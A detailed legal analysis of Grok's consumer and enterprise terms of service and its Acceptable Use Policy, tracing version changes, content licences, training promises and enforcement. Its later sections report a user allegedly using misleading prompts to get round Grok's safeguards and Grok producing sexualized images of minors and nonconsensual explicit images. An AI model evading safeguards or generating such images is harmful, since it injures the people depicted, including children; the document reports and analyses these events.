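# xAI's Terms of Service for Grok: The Consumer and Enterprise Contracts

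## Which contract applies, and how it has changed

Grok is a conversational AI system built on large language models. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, developed it and offered it under the xAI name until autumn 2026. The contracts now name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC ("SpaceXSI"), a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas. Which contract applies depends mostly on how a person reaches Grok: through its own website and apps, inside the social network X, through an employer's subscription, or through other companies' software that calls the model over an API (application programming interface).

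SpaceXSI publishes two contracts of its own, both dated 27 October 2026. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) is for individuals who use Grok, the online encyclopedia Grokipedia and related services. Its enterprise *Terms of Service* (2026) is for businesses and developers, including everyone who buys API access. Earlier versions have the same two titles, so only the date distinguishes them from the current ones.

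### The documents and their rank

Both contracts bind the user to the Acceptable Use Policy (AUP), a separate list of forbidden uses. Consumers agree to it by using the service. For businesses, SpaceXSI incorporates the AUP by reference, which means that naming it in the contract makes it part of the contract. The consumer terms also list the AUP among "other helpful resources", next to the FAQs and the Help Center. This is misleading, because the same terms require users to comply with the AUP, and users can lose their accounts for breaching it.

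SpaceXSI states in the consumer terms that the privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms", but users acknowledge in the same contract that the company may collect, use and disclose their data as the policy describes. Because the company's description of its own conduct is outside the contract, a user would struggle to sue for breach of these terms if a statement in the policy were broken, though other law might support a claim. Consumers are also bound by supplementary terms for particular products and by regional terms for Australia and Europe. The Australian terms prevail over the main text where the two conflict.

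A business customer's contract also includes an order form and a data processing addendum. The order form, which may be just an online purchase confirmation, names the products and fees. The addendum sets rules for personal data that SpaceXSI handles on the customer's behalf, and it applies automatically once the customer submits such data. The customer's own terms, such as conditions on a purchase order, have no effect even if SpaceXSI signs the document or clicks "accept" in the customer's supplier portal.

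It is less clear what happens when the order form and the enterprise terms conflict. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2024) of 23 December, the earliest known enterprise text, provided that the general terms prevailed unless the order form expressly said otherwise. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) of 12 May had the same rule for "purchase terms". The October text has no general rule. Instead, the order form overrides individual clauses, including those on subscription length, payment dates and how long SpaceXSI keeps content. A customer who has negotiated some other exception would do well to have the order form state that the exception prevails.

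### Four users

The consumer terms apply to anyone who opens grok.com or the Grok app with a private account. They also apply to visitors without an account, because SpaceXSI treats access as acceptance. Users must be at least 13, and those under 18 need permission from a parent, who is then bound too. Which contract applies depends more on the product than on the purpose. A freelance designer who does client work in the ordinary app is still under the consumer terms. A hobbyist who buys API access to build a bot for friends is under the enterprise terms, although these are worded for business customers and open only to adults.

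When someone uses Grok inside X, X's own Terms of Service govern. In the earliest known consumer text, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) of 2 January, people who reached parts of the service through an X account "must also agree" to X's terms, so the two contracts could both apply. The 14 February edition of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) excluded the version of Grok on X.

A user who logs in to grok.com with X credentials agrees that SpaceXSI may, "subject to disclosures", import the user's X profile, location information, post history and earlier conversations with Grok on X. A chat that began under X's contract can therefore end up in an account governed by SpaceXSI's. Until at least April 2026, this transfer happened only if the user opted in.

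X also replaced its terms of 15 November 2024 with a version effective from 15 January 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Under the January terms, prompts and Grok's answers counted as the user's "Content", with the same licence and enforcement rules as posts. The terms also banned "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to break its own rules. The article's headline goes further than this supports, because a licence to share material is not evidence that X shares private chats. X updated its terms again in October 2026, so the January version is no longer current.

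An employee with a work email address is the hardest of the four to assign to a contract. In the consumer terms, SpaceXSI warns that such an account "may be linked" to the employer's subscription, and that the employer's administrator may then access, monitor and control it under the enterprise terms. SpaceXSI does not say that the consumer terms then stop applying. On one reading, the employee has become a "Permitted User", someone who uses Grok solely on the employer's behalf and for whom the employer is responsible. On another, the consumer contract that the employee accepted at sign-up still applies as well. The difference matters because SpaceXSI takes much wider rights over content from consumers than from businesses. Suppose a bookkeeper opens an account with her office address in March and asks Grok about a medical worry, and her firm buys a subscription in November. If SpaceXSI links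 the account, nothing in the clause prevents the administrator from reading the March conversation.

Under the enterprise terms, someone who uses Grok through another company's app, such as a language-tutoring service built on the API, is an End User and has no direct contract with SpaceXSI. The tutoring company is the customer. It is responsible for what its End Users do, and it must hold them to terms of service and a use policy "no less protective" of SpaceXSI than the enterprise terms and the AUP. The AUP's rules therefore reach the learner through the tutoring company's own policy. SpaceXSI can still block particular prompts or answers without notice and ask the tutoring company to cut off an offending user.

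### Names and versions

The January 2025 consumer terms name "xAI, L.L.C." as the contracting party but, on the same page, list X.AI LLC as the contact for copyright complaints and withdrawals. The enterprise terms had named X.AI LLC ten days earlier, and the consumer terms named it from February, so "xAI, L.L.C." looks more like a drafting error than a different company.

Consumer versions up to xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 10 April 2026, also describe xAI as "a separate company from X Corp.", the company behind X. Musk had announced in March 2025 that xAI had acquired X Corp. and that a single holding company would own both. The description could still be literally true, because two subsidiaries of one parent are legally separate companies, but it gave readers little idea of how close the two were. The current terms omit it and list X, SpaceX and Cursor among SpaceXSI's corporate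 affiliates.

Neither October contract states whether X.AI LLC changed its name or transferred its contracts to another company. Which of these happened makes little difference to existing users, because xAI could already assign the consumer terms to anyone, and either party could assign the enterprise terms to an affiliate or successor without the other's consent.

Most of the early changes to the consumer terms were additions. The 7 April 2025 edition of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) banned bot access and "distilling", which means training another model to imitate Grok. The 9 June edition of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) made much larger changes. It replaced arbitration with Texas courts and extended the company's licence over user content to "any purpose". On the same day, xAI issued a new enterprise edition, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), with a minimum age of 18.

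There is less evidence for later versions. The evidence for the November 2025 consumer version is a blog post, *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms* (Zhu, 2025), written for Visualping, which sells alerts about changed web pages. Visualping detected the new text on 5 November, which may not be its official date.

The evidence for the 12 October 2026 version is a summary by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. A model generated the summary and no person read it. It lists Texas courts and the class-action waiver as new, although both were in xAI's April text. It also does not identify the earlier version used for comparison, so some of the changes it lists may date from the 11 September version, of which no public copy has been found.

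| Consumer version | Contracting entity | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2 January 2025 | xAI, L.L.C. | Earliest known text; California law and arbitration |
| xAI, 14 February 2025 | X.AI LLC | Grok on X excluded |
| xAI, 7 April 2025 | X.AI LLC | Bans on distilling, bots and pro-terrorist activities |
| xAI, 9 June 2025 | X.AI LLC | Texas courts; licence for "any purpose"; no fixed notice periods for Europeans |
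| November 2025, from Zhu | Probably X.AI LLC | Grokipedia added; one year to bring federal claims |
| xAI, 10 April 2026 | X.AI LLC | Australian safety terms and EU contact points, both absent in June 2025 |
| 11 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 12 October 2026, from ConductAtlas | SpaceXSI | New company name; X data transfer without opt-in; work-email accounts |
| SpaceXSI, 27 October 2026 | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | By this date: clauses on actions Grok takes for users; list of banned uses left to the AUP |

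| Enterprise version | Contracting entity | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 23 December 2024 | X.AI LLC | Earliest known text; general terms prevail over the order form |
| xAI, 9 June 2025 | X.AI LLC | Minimum age of 18 |
| xAI, 12 May 2026 | X.AI LLC | By this date: company may amend alone; data addendum incorporated |
| SpaceXSI, 27 October 2026 | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | Amendments need both parties' signatures |

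The AUP is dated separately from the contracts, with versions of 2 January 2025, 11 May 2026 (reported) and 14 August 2026. The contracts may be older than the tables suggest, because the January 2025 consumer page and the December 2024 enterprise page both refer to previous versions.

### How a change takes effect

SpaceXSI changes the consumer terms by posting a new version. For a material change, it promises only to update the "Effective" date at the top of the page, though the date on the October page is labelled "Last Updated". Anyone who continues to use Grok accepts the new version, and anyone who disagrees must stop using it. Subscribers get "reasonable notice" of a price increase, which takes effect at the next renewal. The April 2026 terms still promised 30 days' notice.

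Under the February and April 2025 terms, users could opt out of arbitration by emailing xAI within 30 days of an update. If they opted out of an update, "the last set of agreed upon Terms" continued to apply. xAI removed this option in June 2025, along with the arbitration clause.

Because users accept the terms by using the service, two people can be under different versions on the same day. For example, a user with a free account might have last opened Grok on 1 June 2026. The April terms let xAI delete the account after more than a year of inactivity. The October terms let SpaceXSI delete it after 120 days, which for this user ended on 29 September. But the user has not used the service since the terms changed, so they have a fair argument that the April terms still apply. SpaceXSI, however, applies its clauses on courts and governing law to disputes "regardless of when the conduct relating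 to the dispute arose".

Consumers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland have somewhat more protection. SpaceXSI may change their terms when "necessary", for example after a change in the law or to make the service work better. Until June 2025, xAI also promised them at least 14 days' notice, and a month for particularly significant changes. SpaceXSI must now take only "proportionate measures, if required" to notify them. They may object to a change, but those who object "must discontinue" using Grok.

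Businesses gained the most from the October revision. Under the May text, xAI could on its own amend the enterprise terms. If it judged that a change materially affected customers, it would make "commercially reasonable efforts" to give 30 days' notice, and continued use then counted as acceptance. Under the October text, an amendment binds only if both parties sign it. Customers who joined under the May terms presumably accepted the new rule by continuing to use the service after SpaceXSI posted it.

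The signature rule does not cover the AUP or the data processing addendum. The enterprise terms incorporate each "as it may be updated from time to time", and SpaceXSI writes both. If SpaceXSI changed the AUP to ban some kind of automated advice, the tutoring company would have to comply and bring its End Users' terms into line, even though it had signed nothing new. It would risk suspension if it did not. The usual cap on liability also does not protect the company if it breaches the AUP.

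SpaceXSI can also end the whole agreement on 30 days' notice, with a refund of prepaid fees for the unused period. If a customer refuses to sign an amendment, SpaceXSI can therefore drop the customer, and the old terms would last only about another month. The customer can also end the agreement on 30 days' notice, but still owes any minimum spending it agreed to in the order form.

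## What users may not do, and the role of the Acceptable Use Policy

Almost every rule about what people may not do with Grok is now in the Acceptable Use Policy (AUP), which SpaceXSI can change without anyone's signature. In early 2025 the AUP was a short list, and xAI kept some of its most important bans in the contracts.

### From a short list to a long one

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), dated 2 January, has three headings. Under "Comply with the law" are seven items, among them copyright infringement, fraud, hacking and the sexualization of children. "Do not harm people or property" covers serious harm to human life, weapons of mass destruction, destruction of property and unauthorized actions on behalf of others. Under "Respect guardrails and don't mislead", xAI told users not to get round Grok's safeguards and to disclose their use of AI.

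SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 14 August, has the same headings but is more than twice as long. Nearly all the new text is under "Comply with the law", which has grown from seven items to 24. Many of them are not crimes. For example, someone who tricks Grok into telling a crude joke has probably broken no law, but has breached the AUP by jailbreaking the model.

| Subject | 2 January 2025 | 14 August 2026 |
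|---|---|---|
| Images of real people | No pornographic likenesses; no violations of privacy or publicity rights | Also no undressing or "nudifying", and no deceptive impersonation |
| Safeguards | No circumvention without "official blessing" | No jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads); circumvention needs "official written consent" |
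| Copying Grok | No specific rule | No distilling, scraping or reselling of Outputs; no competing products |
| Labelling AI content | Users should disclose AI use | Also no removal of watermarks or of hidden data showing a file's origin |
| Decisions about people | No specific rule | No high-stakes automated decisions |

In 2025, people could use Grok "as you see fit" as long as they were "a good human" and followed the rules. SpaceXSI has since dropped "as you see fit" but kept the "good human" condition. This changes little, because the same conditions applied either way. The change from "blessing" to "written consent" matters more, because an xAI engineer's spoken approval might have counted as a blessing but is not written consent.

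The ban on nudifying also covers altering a real person's image to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". Under the 2025 text, a user who put a colleague in a bikini could have argued that the image was not pornographic, though it might still have violated her privacy or publicity rights. The new wording makes that argument much harder. This wording predates the August version. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) quotes it from a copy captured on 12 July and gives the copy's printed date as 26 June. xAI may have added it even earlier.

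The ban on nudifying has no express exception for consent. SpaceXSI lists nudifying as an example of infringing privacy or publicity rights, so a swimwear model who edits her own photographs could fairly argue that the ban does not apply to her, because she invades nobody's privacy. However, she might have to make that argument in an appeal after losing her account.

### How the contracts' own lists disappeared

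The January 2025 consumer terms had a separate list of forbidden uses, in which xAI banned developing competing models and making high-stakes automated decisions. Neither ban was in the AUP of the same date. The consumer terms of 10 April 2026 still had such a list, and ConductAtlas found one of its items in a copy captured on 5 May. The list was gone by 27 October. SpaceXSI now forbids "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activities" and refers users to the AUP for the rest.

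xAI therefore removed the list from the consumer terms between May and late October, probably in September or October, since the next known version after April's is from 11 September. The AUP had a similar list by 14 August, so consumers were probably subject to two overlapping lists for some weeks.

The enterprise terms changed in a similar way. On 12 May 2026 they still listed 13 restrictions, from renting out the service to spreading malware. The October text keeps only a few, mostly about Output and personal data. ConductAtlas records an enterprise version dated 14 August, the same day as the current AUP, so the list may well have moved then.

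Merging the lists has changed who some of the rules apply to. Neither the May enterprise terms nor the 2025 AUP banned high-stakes automated decisions. The ban now applies to banks, insurers and recruiters that buy API access, which are far more likely than a private user to make such decisions in bulk.

Australian consumers still face an additional list of prohibitions in their regional terms. They may not upload, or even "attempt to generate", five kinds of material, including instructions for crime and depictions of "abhorrent or offensive fetish or fantasy practices", with incest as the example. A novelist in Perth who asks Grok for a scene about incest may therefore be in breach, although no specific rule in the AUP prohibits the same request from a novelist in Toronto.

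The AUP also applies to some people who never use SpaceXSI's service. xAI released Grok 2, an older model, for anyone to download. Its licence, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, allows commercial use only if the user abides by "all of the guardrails" in the AUP. The licence links to the AUP's web page and names its headings. A company that built a product on Grok 2 in 2025 could therefore be bound by an AUP that has since more than doubled in length. The company could argue that it accepted only the earlier version, and the quoted clause does not specify which version applies.

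### Passing the rules on, and enforcing them

The October terms require a business customer to bind both its End Users and its Permitted Users to equally protective rules. In May, xAI required such rules only for End Users. The change means a firm also needs an enforceable use policy for its own staff and contractors. If an End User builds another product on the customer's product, the people who use it are also End Users, and SpaceXSI holds the original customer "fully responsible and liable" for all of them.

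US federal agencies have more protection against changes to the Acceptable Use Policy than other customers do. Their version of the enterprise terms, published by the reseller Carahsoft, attaches the policy as an exhibit that xAI may update only "non-materially".

SpaceXSI may monitor business use for compliance, and may slow or block prompts and answers if it reasonably believes someone has broken the rules. Each side must tell the other about a suspected breach and cooperate in investigating it, for example by sharing logs. Customers who use Zero Data Retention (ZDR), an API option under which SpaceXSI deletes prompts and answers almost immediately, may have the only record of what happened.

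Suspending a whole account is harder, because SpaceXSI must first reasonably determine that the customer's use materially breaches the agreement, involves misuse or illegal activity, or could harm its systems or other customers. It must then warn the customer and allow at least two business days to fix the problem. SpaceXSI can skip this waiting period if the case involves illegal activity, an urgent security risk, imminent harm to its systems or other customers, or repeated material violations. The customer still owes fees during the suspension, and SpaceXSI may also charge it the costs of suspending and restoring access.

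This is still a clear improvement on the May text, which let xAI suspend a customer immediately for anything it judged to violate the AUP. Customers who pay late are worse off, because SpaceXSI may now suspend them after 15 days instead of 30, with no further time to pay.

Besides blocking prompts, SpaceXSI may take "any other remedial action it deems appropriate" without notice. If that includes suspension, the two-day rule would have little effect, and much of the improvement would be lost. A customer could argue that the specific rule on suspension should prevail over the general phrase, since courts usually read contracts that way.

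Consumers have no right to fix a violation before SpaceXSI acts. It may suspend or delete an account without notice if it decides, "at our sole discretion", that the user broke the AUP. The user gets no refund unless the law requires one and may not come back under another account, but may appeal by email. For Europeans, SpaceXSI promises to act only on "a reasonable and valid basis".

### Competing models and training on Output

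SpaceXSI forbids anyone to use Grok or its Outputs to develop "machine learning models or any products or services that compete with SpaceXSI". It is unclear whether "that compete" also limits "machine learning models". If it does not, a student is not allowed to ask Grok for help writing a spam filter that uses machine learning.

A court seems more likely to adopt the narrow reading, although the wide one fits the grammar slightly better because the word "any" seems to start a new item. The narrow reading matches the consumer terms in force from January 2025 to April 2026, which banned "models or services that compete with xAI" and plainly meant competing models. SpaceXSI could reply that it changed the words on purpose, but a ban on all machine learning would be odd from a company that offers a coding assistant. Courts also often read unclear standard terms against the party that wrote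 them.

Even then the ban is broad, since it covers indirect competition and SpaceXSI offers a chatbot, an image generator and an encyclopedia. It is also hard to reconcile with the API business. The enterprise terms allow customers to build products on Grok and distribute them, and a general chat app built this way would compete with Grok's own app. The express permission presumably prevails over the ban, but a customer with such a product would be safer if the order form confirmed this.

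The enterprise terms separately ban using Output to train "any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems". The ban applies whether or not the system competes with xAI, and the only exceptions are those in an order form. In May the ban covered only models belonging to the customer or its providers.

Suppose the tutoring company wants software that detects pronunciation mistakes. If Grok writes the code and the company trains the software on its own recordings, the company has not trained anything on Output in the ordinary sense, and it breaches the AUP only on the wide reading. If Grok labels 10,000 learner sentences and the company trains a grammar checker on the labels, the company breaches the enterprise terms, no matter how little the checker competes with Grok. The enterprise clause would not apply to a private user who did the same, but the AUP's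 bans on competing products and on "distilling" Outputs might.

### Safety researchers without consent

An outside researcher who tries to defeat Grok's safeguards without written consent breaches the AUP, even with good motives. SpaceXSI makes an exception for members of an "official Red Team", a group it has authorized to look for weaknesses by attacking the model, and for others with its written consent. This exception appears in the ban on circumventing safeguards but not in the separate ban on jailbreaking, though SpaceXSI could hardly consent to someone circumventing safeguards and then enforce the jailbreaking ban against them. The AUP does not explain how to apply for consent.

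Milder testing is harder to classify. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates media for families, assessed Grok in January and found that it gave detailed explanations of dangerous ideas even in "Kids Mode". Asking a blunt question and recording the answer doesn't circumvent anything, but "adversarial prompting" is undefined, and SpaceXSI could apply the term to any prompt written in the hope of a bad answer.

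Some useful research doesn't require attacking the model. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), a researcher found in July that the coding assistant Grok Build was sending entire code repositories to storage controlled by the company, which then promised to delete the data. A researcher would have a good argument that the AUP allows monitoring the traffic leaving their own computer, but decompiling the program to find the cause would breach the AUP unless the applicable law protects decompiling.

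Business accounts used to be worse for this work, because xAI's enterprise terms forbade customers in June 2025 to use tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" the services, and still did in May 2026. The October terms and the AUP do not repeat the ban. However, SpaceXSI treats "performance information relating to the Services" as its own confidential information, so a customer may now be free to benchmark Grok but not to publish the scores. The consumer terms have no such clause, which makes a private account the safer choice for a researcher who wants to publish. Researchers could also study Grok 2, because the licence clause that ties commercial use to the AUP does not tie research to it, but the results may not hold for current models.

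### High-stakes automated decisions

The AUP forbids "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect a person's safety, rights or well-being, and gives credit, education, jobs, housing, insurance, law and medicine as examples. SpaceXSI does not define "automated", and most of the difficult cases depend on what that word means.

A letting agency breaks the rule if it has Grok score applicants and automatically rejects everyone below 60, but probably not if Grok only summarizes the applications and the agency's staff read and decide each one. If a clerk approves Grok's rankings at 200 an hour, a person is formally in charge but the decision is automated in practice, and SpaceXSI could reasonably treat it as a breach. The tutoring company is safe enough using Grok to mark homework, but not using it alone to decide who is admitted to a course.

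SpaceXSI's ban probably applies even to decisions that the law allows. A customer might argue that it covers only unlawful decisions, because it is listed under "Not complying with laws or regulations". But other items already require users to obey the law, so that reading would make the ban nearly pointless.

The rule also covers important decisions made "for" a person, which may conflict with Grok's newer abilities. SpaceXSI's consumer terms provide for Agentic Actions, steps that Grok takes on the user's behalf, including dealings with banks. If a man tells Grok to choose his mother's health insurance and sign her up, he has arguably automated an insurance decision for her. He would be more likely to comply with the rule if he, or preferably his mother, approved the plan first.

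### The Harwood suit and the images of winter 2025–26

xAI took the AUP to court on 14 July 2026, when it sued Terry Wayne Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, the company alleged that Harwood had opened several accounts and used "misleading prompts" to get round Grok's safeguards. He had allegedly turned ordinary photographs of adults and children into sexually explicit images, in breach of the terms of service and the AUP.

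xAI asked the federal court in northern Texas to declare that Harwood broke the terms and to award unspecified damages. It also wanted an order permanently barring him from Grok, as the Reuters story in Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026) adds. In the complaint, xAI put its enforcement in 2026 at 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. As far as is known, the court has not yet ruled, and the claims against Harwood remain allegations.

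If the conduct ended with Harwood's arrest, the AUP of June 2026 came too late to apply to it. For the images of children, xAI could rely on the 2025 AUP, which already banned sexualizing children and circumventing safeguards. That version's ban on pornographic likenesses would cover the images of adults. Damages may be harder to win than the declaration, because Harwood could argue that much of the "significant legal risk and reputational damage" xAI claims came from Grok's wider record.

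On 2 January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had created and published images of minors in minimal clothing on X, "in apparent violation of its own acceptable use policy". Common Sense Media estimated that Grok received nearly 6,700 requests an hour for sexually suggestive or nudifying images in early January. Two weeks later, xAI blocked the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

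The AUP's bans are addressed to users, so Grok itself cannot violate them, and xAI did not promise in the AUP that the model would refuse forbidden requests. Other developers have linked their use policies more closely to their models' behavior. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the risks Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid correspond closely to the bans in that model's use policy. It is also doubtful that xAI's AUP applied to these images, since X's terms govern Grok on X. Still, the reports show that the rule against sexualizing children did not stop Grok from producing such images when users asked.

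People suing xAI say the company is responsible for non-consensual sexual images made with Grok. Plaintiffs in a class suit, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, allege that xAI took "little to no action" to prevent such images and did not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data as its competitors do. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed another class action in California in March for three victims whose real photographs were used to make abuse images. It alleges that xAI knowingly designed and profited from the tool, partly by licensing it to other companies' apps. If so, some of the images came through business customers, whose contracts required them to pass on xAI's rules.

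The company's own statements partly support the plaintiffs. In the January 2025 consumer terms, xAI advertised an "Unhinged Mode" whose answers were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", though it compared them to amateur stand-up comedy. SpaceX later disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that modes of this kind had generated nonconsensual explicit images, including of minors, and that it had reserved over $500 million for possible litigation losses. These details come from an AI-generated summary in OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026).

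Similar claims followed the Harwood suit. In September, a survivor of child abuse sued in California, alleging that Grok had used real images of her abuse to generate new ones, according to the OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, also mentions a case in London's High Court on whether the developer is responsible for what its users make.

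xAI's case against Harwood and the victims' cases against xAI could both succeed. A user can break the rules of a product whose maker was careless in designing it. The contract makes users responsible for what they generate, but that is an agreement between the company and its users, and a child whose photograph someone else uploaded never accepted it. A judgment against Harwood would therefore not decide the claims in California or London.

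## Who owns prompts and answers, and what the company may do with them

A consumer can own all of a chat with Grok and still have no contractual right to stop SpaceXSI from publishing it, because ownership is separate from the company's licence to use the text. Permission to train models on the chat and how long the company keeps it are also separate matters. SpaceXSI does not delete a chat sooner if the consumer switches off training, and its licence continues after the chat is deleted.

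### What consumers own

Under the October consumer terms, users "retain" their ownership rights to User Content "as between" themselves and SpaceXSI. The phrase "as between" limits this to those two parties, so a user who pastes in a newspaper article does not become its owner. "Retain" also fits Grok's answers poorly, since the user did not have them before. The wording was clearer until June 2025. Users kept their rights to the Input and, in xAI's January 2025 wording, "own the Output".

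The clause still has the heading "You Own Your User Content", so SpaceXSI would struggle to claim that it owns an answer. But the company transfers any rights it may hold in answers only to businesses, not to consumers. Copyright law may give little or no protection to machine-written text, in which case the user could not stop a stranger from copying it.

In April 2026, xAI asked users only to credit Grok when they used its Output. SpaceXSI now requires them "to obtain our permission" and to credit the service when they use Output or the company's name and logos. Read literally, this term requires a user to get permission before sending an email that Grok drafted. The sentence refers to the Brand Guidelines, so the company probably had its trademarks in mind, but the wording also covers Output used without them.

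### How the consumer licence grew

From the start, the licence has been irrevocable, perpetual, transferable and sublicensable, and has included a right to publish. The main changes have been to its purposes and the kinds of material it covers. xAI also loosened two other data clauses over the same period.

| Consumer version | Licence over content | X data at login | Sharing of usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
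| 2 January 2025 | Three listed purposes | Opt-in: activity, posts, Grok chats | Only de-identified or aggregated |
| 14 February 2025 | Adds a right to aggregate content | Opt-in; adds profile, location, preferences | No change |
| 7 April 2025 | No change | Opt-in; adds usage data | Pseudonymized data also allowed |
| 9 June 2025 | "Any purpose"; display in public forums | Opt-in; adds date of birth | No limit on form |
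| 10 April 2026 | No change | No change | No change |
| 27 October 2026 | All media; likeness and voice | User agrees by logging in | No change |

The three purposes in the January 2025 terms were running the service, improving products along with "other business purposes", and enforcing the rules or obeying the law. "Other business purposes" was broad, but xAI's examples were data analysis, market research and product development, so a user whose poem appeared in an advertisement could have argued that advertising was a different kind of use. In June 2025, xAI removed that argument by changing the terms to allow use "for any purpose".

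By October 2026, SpaceXSI had extended the licence to all media "now known or later developed" and to "anything referenced therein". Taken literally, the second phrase could cover works that a prompt only mentions. If a novelist asks Grok for a title for her unpublished book, she has arguably licensed the whole manuscript, though a court would probably resist such a surprising result. SpaceXSI describes the enterprise licence as non-exclusive but not the consumer one, though a user who owns her content can presumably go on using it.

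The likeness clause, which was not in the April text, gives SpaceXSI the same rights over a person's image and voice as over the rest of the content. Suppose a man uploads a wedding video and asks Grok to shorten it. He has promised that he has every consent SpaceXSI needs, including the guests'. He cannot sign away a guest's rights, so a guest could still object if her face appeared in an advertisement. But he would have broken his promise to the company and might have to cover its losses.

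As with X's licence, this does not show that SpaceXSI publishes private chats, but a user who objected to publication would have to rely on privacy law or another law.

### Training, staff review and deletion

Logged-in users can choose whether SpaceXSI uses their content to improve its products and train its models. The company does not state the default in the terms, but in January 2025 xAI called the choice an opt-out, which implies that training was on unless the user turned it off. The licence for "any purpose" has no express exception for people who switch training off, but a court would probably hold the company to the setting, since the choice would otherwise be meaningless.

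People who use Grok without logging in get no such choice. In January 2025 they agreed that xAI would use their data for model training. Since June 2025 they have granted "full rights" for product development as well, "where permitted".

Staff may read chats regardless of the user's training setting. xAI first disclosed this in its February 2025 terms, which restricted access to "a limited number" of authorized personnel. That phrase remained in April 2026, but SpaceXSI has since removed it. One permitted reason for review is "improving product features", which is hard to reconcile with a setting that is supposed to let users refuse to have their chats used for product improvement. A user who has opted out could fairly object to review for that reason, though not to an investigation of misuse.

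SpaceXSI gives no date for deleting ordinary chats. If a user deletes a chat or holds it in Private Chat, the company queues it for deletion, which may take up to 30 days, "except as required by law". That exception is new since April and would most obviously cover a court order to preserve evidence. SpaceXSI does not promise to retrain a model that has already used the chat.

xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* names X.AI LLC as the controller of Europeans' personal information, meaning the company that decides why and how to use it. European data protection law lets people ask a controller for access to their data and, in many cases, for its erasure, even if they have granted the company a licence by contract.

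### Data from X, usage data and feedback

When users log in with X credentials, the import can include posts "to and from all accounts (public or protected)" that they can view. Only approved followers can see a protected account's posts. If a woman with a protected account replies to a follower who then logs in to grok.com through X, SpaceXSI may copy her reply into his account, even if she has never used Grok. Under the earlier rule, he would have had to opt in first. He can avoid the X import clause by logging in with Google or Apple.

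Usage data is technical information about how someone uses the service and on what device. Unlike chats, this data belongs to the company, and users assign the company any rights they have in it. In January 2025 xAI promised to share usage data with third parties only in de-identified or aggregated form. In April it also allowed itself to share pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces the person's name but someone with the key can still identify them. In June it deleted the limit. The October terms also exclude "system metadata and logs" from Output, which makes it harder for users to claim them as their own.

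Under the current terms, users also assign xAI all rights in their feedback. A user who rates an answer therefore gives the company the rights to the rating and any accompanying suggestion, though the whole conversation probably does not count as feedback. In an earlier privacy policy, xAI warned that it might collect feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even from people who had opted out of training.

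### The Grokipedia licence

Grokipedia articles are not Output, so users do not own them. SpaceXSI offers them under the same community licence as the downloadable Grok 2 model. "Certain" content may also be under a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse with credit if adaptations carry the same licence. SpaceXSI does not identify that content in the terms, so a teacher who wants to reprint an article must find out which licence covers it.

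The community licence, last updated on 4 November (xAI, 2025), applies to anyone who accesses, displays or publishes the covered material. Under this wording, opening an article counts as agreement, though a court might not bind a reader who had no reason to notice the licence. According to Zhu, Visualping detected Grokipedia in the consumer terms the day after that update, so xAI may have revised the licence with the encyclopedia in mind.

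### What businesses own, and the promise not to train

Business customers have a stronger claim to Grok's answers. SpaceXSI assigns them all its rights in the Output, as xAI did in December 2024. It also treats prompts and answers as the customer's confidential information and may show them only to people who need to know and are bound to keep them confidential, who can include potential investors or buyers of the company.

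SpaceXSI's own licence covers what is "reasonably necessary" to provide the service, deal with fraud, abuse and security risks, and carry out safety or compliance work. Until at least June 2025, xAI's licence covered only Input, and the customer could revoke it on reasonable notice. By May 2026, the licence also covered Output and was irrevocable.

The promise not to train on customers' content has changed in almost every known version. In December 2024, xAI promised not to train on it or use it to develop new products "unless agreed otherwise in writing". The June 2025 version had no such exception, though a customer could authorize other uses of its Input in writing. In May 2026, xAI promised without exception not to train any AI system on User Content, but no longer mentioned new products. SpaceXSI has now restored the ban on developing new products, but made the whole promise "subject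 to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings".

It is unclear how much that qualifier takes away. Suppose SpaceXSI adds a setting called "Help improve Grok", switches it on for everyone and announces it by email. On a broad reading, SpaceXSI could then train on the tutoring company's lessons until someone there switched the setting off, without the signed amendment that other changes require. On a narrow reading, it could train on them only if the tutoring company had switched the setting on itself.

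The narrow reading seems better. SpaceXSI's licence does not list training among its purposes, so weakening the promise would not by itself give the company a right to train. A notice alone is also probably not enough, because the promise would then mean little. SpaceXSI could reply that a customer who leaves a visible setting on has made a choice. Customers can avoid this argument by checking their settings and getting an unqualified promise in the order form.

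Under either reading, SpaceXSI may create de-identified data from a customer's use and use it for any lawful purpose. The October text requires irreversible anonymization and prohibits data that reveals any User Content, while the May text did neither. Under the October text, SpaceXSI could count how many requests involve tax questions, but could not keep the questions themselves, even with the names removed.

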